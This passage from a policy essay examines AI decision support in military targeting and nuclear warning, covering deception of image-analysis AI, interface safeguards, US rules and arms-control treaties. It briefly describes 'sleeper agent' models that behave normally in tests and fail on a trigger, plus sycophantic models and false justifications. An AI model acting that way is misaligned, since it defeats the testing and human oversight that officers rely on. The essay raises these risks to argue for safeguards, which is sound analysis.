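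Sensors with several uses make a state's intentions harder to judge. Fetter and Sankaran describe large US and Chinese satellite networks that serve mainly conventional operations, such as following ships. The same satellites could help find nuclear launchers, and a rival could not rule out that use from their orbits. The satellites could therefore make the rival fear for its nuclear forces even if neither side intended that.

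Attacks on shared satellites would create a similar problem. An enemy that disabled the US infrared satellites to help a regional offensive would also blind the nuclear warning system, and Washington might reasonably fear that blinding it was the purpose. Fetter and Sankaran expect large numbers of small satellites to make such systems more resilient, because losing a few would matter less.

### Deception and manipulated data

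An opponent can try to make software miss real objects, report false ones or learn errors from altered data. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) examines such threats to AI that analyses satellite images. The software may be deceived by changes that would not fool a person, so an analyst who never opens the image loses a useful check.

Decoys that protect a state's missiles can make war less likely by reassuring its leaders that they need not fire first. Fetter and Sankaran count new methods of deception among the technologies that could help nuclear forces survive. A third party could gain by provoking two rivals when neither can tell who was responsible for a hostile act. Schelling credits the scholar Arthur Lee Burns with analysing this danger.

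Even the possibility of deception makes reassuring evidence less convincing. Suppose a leader puts the chance of attack at 50 per cent, then sees an image of the rival's launchers back in their garages. If this image would appear 95 per cent of the time when the rival had stood down and 5 per cent of the time when it was about to attack, the chance of attack falls to 5 per cent. If an attacker could fake the image half the time, the chance falls only to about 34 per cent. A rival that has sent every launcher back may therefore still fail to reassure the other side.

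### When surveillance reassures

Surveillance can also stop the loop by showing leaders that a threat is smaller than they feared. In 1961, American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Soviet boasts and many US estimates had suggested. Leaders with poor surveillance have to allow for the worst case, but better surveillance may show them that most of the rival's forces have stayed at home.

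The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a well-documented example of verified restraint. It banned a class of Soviet missile that inspectors could confuse with a permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how experts developed radiation detectors that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons they emitted, with little disruption to the forces under inspection. The Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed observation flights, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes as a way to show that neither side was hiding missile deployments.

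Both treaties depended on cooperation that rivals may withdraw in a crisis. Surveillance without consent can also reveal alarming things. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that independent researchers used open sources to discover 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. A state that fears a first strike might build many silos so that some survive, but it could also use the missiles inside to attack.

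Schelling distinguished inspection that catches a cheat from inspection that lets an innocent state prove its innocence. The second may be easier in a crisis, because a government that does not want war has good reason to help. It could fly its bombers where the rival's radar would see them turning back. In the imagined crisis, the rival could park its launchers in the open and invite the first state to photograph them, if it were willing to leave them vulnerable.

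The main objection to relying on surveillance for reassurance is that it can also reveal when a state's forces are vulnerable. Schelling recalls that hurricane winds once immobilised a large share of the B-36 bombers that the US then relied on for retaliation. A Soviet inspector at the airfields could have confirmed that the US was not about to attack, but would also have learned that the bombers could not escape a Soviet attack. The detectors used under the INF Treaty largely avoided this problem, because inspectors needed to know the type of missile in front of them, not where it would be the following week.

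## Procedures, design and rules that protect human judgement

A government can change its own software, staff procedures and laws without a rival's consent, which inspections require. Each safeguard helps against a particular failure, but most take time, need staff or cause some correct warnings to be missed.

| Failure | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An old record looks current | Age and source on screen, with a limit on age | Delay while somebody gets a new image |
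| A score looks like a probability | Hit rates from similar past cases | Little help where there are few past cases |
| Everyone settles on one explanation | Written rival explanations | Analysts' time, and space for weak ideas |
| Reviewers copy each other | A reviewer who starts from the raw evidence | More trained staff |
| The machine's answer shapes the person's | A human judgement recorded first | People reject more correct advice |
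| People stop looking for errors | Drills with deliberately wrong outputs | Practice time and more false alarms |

### What the screen shows

A target record should show the date of the newest image or report that somebody compared with the target's label. The date of the last edit can be misleading. If a clerk corrected the spelling of a building's name last week, the database may list the record as a week old, although nobody has looked at the building for ten years. The screen should also show the source of each item, so that an officer can see when two symbols on the map come from the same radio intercept.

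Commanders can bypass a warning about old data, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike, so software could block approval of a strike until someone has examined a recent image. Thirty days might be a sensible age limit for an image of a headquarters, but a launcher's recorded position can be wrong within minutes. Any strict limit will sometimes let a real launcher escape, so commanders need a way to override it and record why.

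The software could show uncertainty honestly by replacing a score of 0.93 with a statement that 140 of the last 200 similar alerts were right, which is 70 per cent, give or take about six percentage points. With only ten similar alerts, the margin would be about 28 points. In a 2020 experiment, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model, but did not by themselves make the joint decisions more accurate. For accuracy to improve, people also need to know something the model does not.

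Writing down rival explanations is meant to keep analysts from settling too early on one, such as an attack when an exercise would fit the evidence equally well. Intelligence services teach a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts check each piece of evidence against every explanation. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and it may have made judgements less consistent. A shorter version might work better, such as naming two alternatives and the next observation that would distinguish them, but that also needs testing.

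Independent review depends on which sources the reviewer consults. In July 2026, three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would catch errors the AI introduced, but not necessarily errors it copied from existing records. The decades-old US target database is a non-AI source, and it listed the school in Minab as military.

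### Judging first and practising on errors

Asking people to record their own answer before they see the AI's has better experimental support. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people use an AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that made people think first, including one that asked for their own answer, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

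Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found a drawback to recording a judgement before seeing the AI's. In their study of 19 veterinary radiologists, those who first recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

Suppose software issues 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are wrong. Having officers record their own judgement first might raise the share of errors they catch from 40 to 60 per cent, and lower the share of correct alerts they accept from 95 to 93 per cent. They would then catch ten more errors but dismiss 19 more real threats. That trade-off may be acceptable when choosing buildings to bomb but not when warning of incoming missiles. At one minute each, recording judgements on 1,000 targets would also take nearly 17 hours of work,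 though one minute would be a minor delay before a decision about fourteen launchers.

Officers should record their view where a language model can't read it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of sycophancy, in which a model tells its users what they want to hear. A model that had seen the officer's note might agree with it for that reason, and its answer would then not be an independent check on the officer's judgement.

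Drills with planted errors address a different weakness, people's tendency to miss things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked participants to find tools in images resembling baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. People who expect more targets also tend to report more that aren't there.

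Airport security services insert pictures of fictitious weapons into live scans to keep screeners alert. Missile warning centres can't safely do this, as NORAD found in 1979 when a test scenario got into its live system. They can run drills on a separate copy of the system, but then the crew knows it is a drill. The method is easier to use with target lists, because trainers could plant a wrong entry in a list not connected to weapons. For an officer who would otherwise see one wrong alert every 50 nights, one planted error a week would cut the average gap between errors to about six nights.

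The Federation of American Scientists proposal *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends testing nuclear decision-support tools with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests would measure how the whole team performs, which is what matters in a crisis, but they could still miss deliberate sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models altered to behave normally in tests and fail when a chosen trigger appears.

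### Matching the response to the evidence

Even with good safeguards, leaders will often have to respond before they know what a warning means. Phua's RSIS commentary proposes procedures that separate internal alerts, reversible readiness measures, visible movements, public signals and commitments to allies. Before acting on an AI-supported warning, leaders would ask whether others would see the response, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it limits their later options before they understand the situation.

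Suppose software reports that a rival is dispersing its missiles, as with the fourteen launchers in the imagined crisis.

| Response | Visible? | Reversible? | Creates commitments? | Narrows options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call in analysts and request another satellite pass | Hardly | Yes | No | No |
| Call bomber crews to their bases | Perhaps, through radio traffic | Yes, within hours | No | Slightly, as crews tire |
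| Fly the bombers to scattered airfields | Yes, by satellite | The flight is, but the rival's reaction may not be | Not formally | Yes, as crews and spare parts run short |
| Publicly accuse the rival of preparing an attack | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes, because retreat becomes embarrassing |
| Promise to fight alongside an ally | Usually | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

The leader could order the first two steps on a weak warning. The second step also gives the leader more time. If crews waiting beside their aircraft can disperse in 30 minutes instead of an hour, the leader can decide 30 minutes later.

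Dispersing the bombers is the difficult case, because it protects them but may also frighten the rival into attacking. Suppose the chance of attack is 10 per cent if the bombers stay at base, and an attack would cause a loss of 100 units if they are there and 40 if they are dispersed. Staying then has an expected loss of 10 units. If dispersal raises the chance of attack to 18 per cent, its expected loss is 7.2 units, so the bombers should go. At 30 per cent, the expected loss is 12 units, so they should stay. The two options are equal at 25 per cent. A leader therefore needs an estimate of how the rival will react, which a more accurate count of launchers does not provide.

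Public accusations and promises to allies need stronger evidence than either kind of bomber alert because they are harder to take back. But an opponent who knows a government waits for strong evidence can try to keep the evidence ambiguous until it is too late. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous, and argues for the questions without reporting results from exercises. Staff could test the questions fairly cheaply by giving two groups of officers the same ambiguous warnings, but only one group the questions, and counting each group's unnecessary visible steps and late responses.

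### US rules and the software they leave out

The Pentagon already requires some of these safeguards for weapons. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators" and tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The directive covers weapons such as homing missiles, but not the software that ranks their targets.

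Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision support. They would require one named, accountable person for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target, careful human review at each stage, and readable records of the system's reasoning. A named person is more likely to check, and records make mistakes easier to investigate. They also want the records to be "faithful", because language models can produce false justifications, but this requirement is harder to verify.

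Deciding which software the rules should cover is difficult, because even a weather forecast influences where aircraft drop bombs. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would cover AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on using force, including operational planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". He says that ordinary planning staffs contain many specialists who check each other, whereas an AI's reasons are almost impossible to follow. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but fears that restrictions would not loosen quickly enough as the software improved.

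The Senate committee's draft is more specific about safeguards. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would require ways for people to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central record of failures and near misses. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting. Both bills were still drafts when Liang wrote in the summer of 2026, and their prospects were uncertain.

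A record of near misses, in which officers rejected a wrong target, could be especially useful. Journalists have no strike to investigate in these cases, so outsiders never learn how often they happen, and other units can't learn from them.

Existing law on AI and nuclear weapons is narrower than the promise to keep a human in the loop. According to FAS, the 2025 defence act includes a policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A president who acted on a false warning from an AI system would still meet that requirement.

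### The push for speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use", Liang reports. Three days later the Pentagon released its AI strategy. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the strategy's main method was a set of fast, narrowly focused projects modelled on Project Maven. Seven had begun by May, including a programme for swarms of drones, a simulator for new tactics and a department-wide platform for commercial language models. Two aim to connect military and intelligence data, which Stanley said would help shift deterrence "from static postures to dynamic pressure". He did not explain the phrase, but pressure on a rival normally has to be visible to work, so dynamic pressure may be hard to combine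 with graded responses.

Officials have a serious case for moving fast. Stanley argued that slow procurement often delivered tools that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem, and that Maven improved because engineers sat with the people using it. Stanley also said that Maven cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the war with Iran from weeks to hours. Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). If soldiers must wait five years for a tool that could warn them of an ambush, some may die because of the delay. Safeguards also benefit from quick revision, since an engineer who watches officers ignore a warning can redesign it the same week.

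But Stanley's figures cover speed, users and targets struck, and include no error rates. Stanley also described Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from deployed operators to the president. Relying on one shared display could remove the kind of second view that helped officers catch the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

On 5 June President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, the national security memorandum on AI. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Assurance means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and controllability includes people's ability to monitor and correct a system. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to write standard testing methods and start a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations. It also required contract terms that bar suppliers from disabling or altering a system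 without the government's approval.

NSPM-11 also cancelled President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject "and associated guidance". That guidance apparently included a ban on removing people from actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decisions, which would have covered warning as well as launch. A classified annex to NSPM-11 may contain a replacement.

The 90-day deadline for revising Directive 3000.09 fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although it may have issued one without making it public. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, had warned Hegseth in a June letter that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement.

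Witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). At the pace of the Iran campaign's first day, requiring another approval would help little unless reviewers also had more time for each target.

The Pentagon has struggled to carry out even its existing plans for safe AI. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that a GAO audit from October found 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI unfinished in April 2026. The division that coordinates the work had filled three of its ten posts. The department counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether they made systems more trustworthy. Officials also told the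 auditors that AI projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

Independent testing has lost staff too. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, from Defense News, reports that in 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut from 126 civilian posts to 30, though it later regained some. The Senate draft would make this office responsible for checking AI systems. Tests with realistic opponents take skilled people months, so a stricter rule with fewer testers would lead to either long delays or superficial tests.

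### What states have promised each other

National rules cannot assure a country that a rival's warning system is safe. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though not China or Russia. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, and calls for training to reduce automation bias. The first version also called for human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the final version, published that November, left this out.

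In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement between the two countries. It rules out letting a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself, but it does not mention the warning a human would rely on when deciding whether to launch.

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2024 affirming that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. A year later it adopted one on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, with the United States and Russia among those voting against. The separate UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons could produce rules that, like Directive 3000.09, do not cover decision support because they are framed around weapons.

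Two older treaties do more about false alarms. A 1971 US-Soviet agreement requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, when either event could create a risk of nuclear war. This requirement applies whether a person or an AI model interprets the signal. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

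| Text | Legally binding? | Covers warning or advice? | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet agreement, 1971 | Yes | Yes, alarms and interference | Compare detections and messages afterwards |
| US-Soviet agreement, 1988 | Yes | Indirectly, by explaining launches in advance | Satellites detect launches without notice |
| Political declaration, 2023 | No | Yes | Published policies, test methods and training |
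| US-China statement, 2024 | No | No, only the decision to use nuclear weapons | Observed procedures, at best |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | No | In general terms | National reports |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | No | Yes | National statements |

Human control is much harder to verify than launch notices, which are easy to check because every missile launch produces heat that satellites can detect. An inspector at a nuclear exercise could see an officer turn a key but could not tell how much the officer had relied on software. The host could also install a different program the next day. Giving inspectors full access to the code would expose weaknesses that an enemy could use.

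States could still exchange evidence that is harder to fake than a promise. They could describe how many people must confirm a warning, let observers attend drills, or report past false alarms once the details are no longer sensitive. These steps might make a rival's behaviour easier to interpret, though they would not prove compliance. A state that knows its rival always confirms a warning by radar has less reason to fear that the rival will react instantly to a flash of heat.

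### Whether a call can arrive in time

Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Transmission is now almost instant, but somebody still has to write and translate the question, and the other side has to find an official who knows the answer. If those steps take two, two and five minutes, the reply comes after nine minutes, which is longer than the seven minutes the president has in Blair's timetable for an intercontinental attack.

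The reply might also prove little, because an attacker would deny the attack. A useful reply includes something the recipient can check. If the other government says that the rocket carries a scientific instrument and will fall into the sea at a given place, radar can soon show whether it is heading there.

A hotline suits missile dispersal much better, since leaders have hours to use it. The first state could ask why the launchers have moved and explain that its own bombers are leaving for safety. Asking would reveal some of what the first state's satellites can see, and the rival might lie or not answer. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular test calls between duty officers can show that a line works, but they can't oblige a government to answer.

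In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches, but it never opened. It would have let each side check an alarm against the other's sensor data without waiting for the two leaders to talk.

Launch notification avoids most of the time pressure because the message arrives before the alarm. Suppose an alarm leaves a 10 per cent chance of attack, states give notice of 80 per cent of harmless launches, and an attacker could disguise an attack as a notified launch only 1 per cent of the time. If the launch matches a notice, the chance of attack falls to about 0.1 per cent. If there is no notice, it rises to about 35 per cent. When a notice gets lost between a foreign ministry and a radar crew, as Norway's did in 1995, the crew may therefore be more alarmed than if nobody had agreed to send one.
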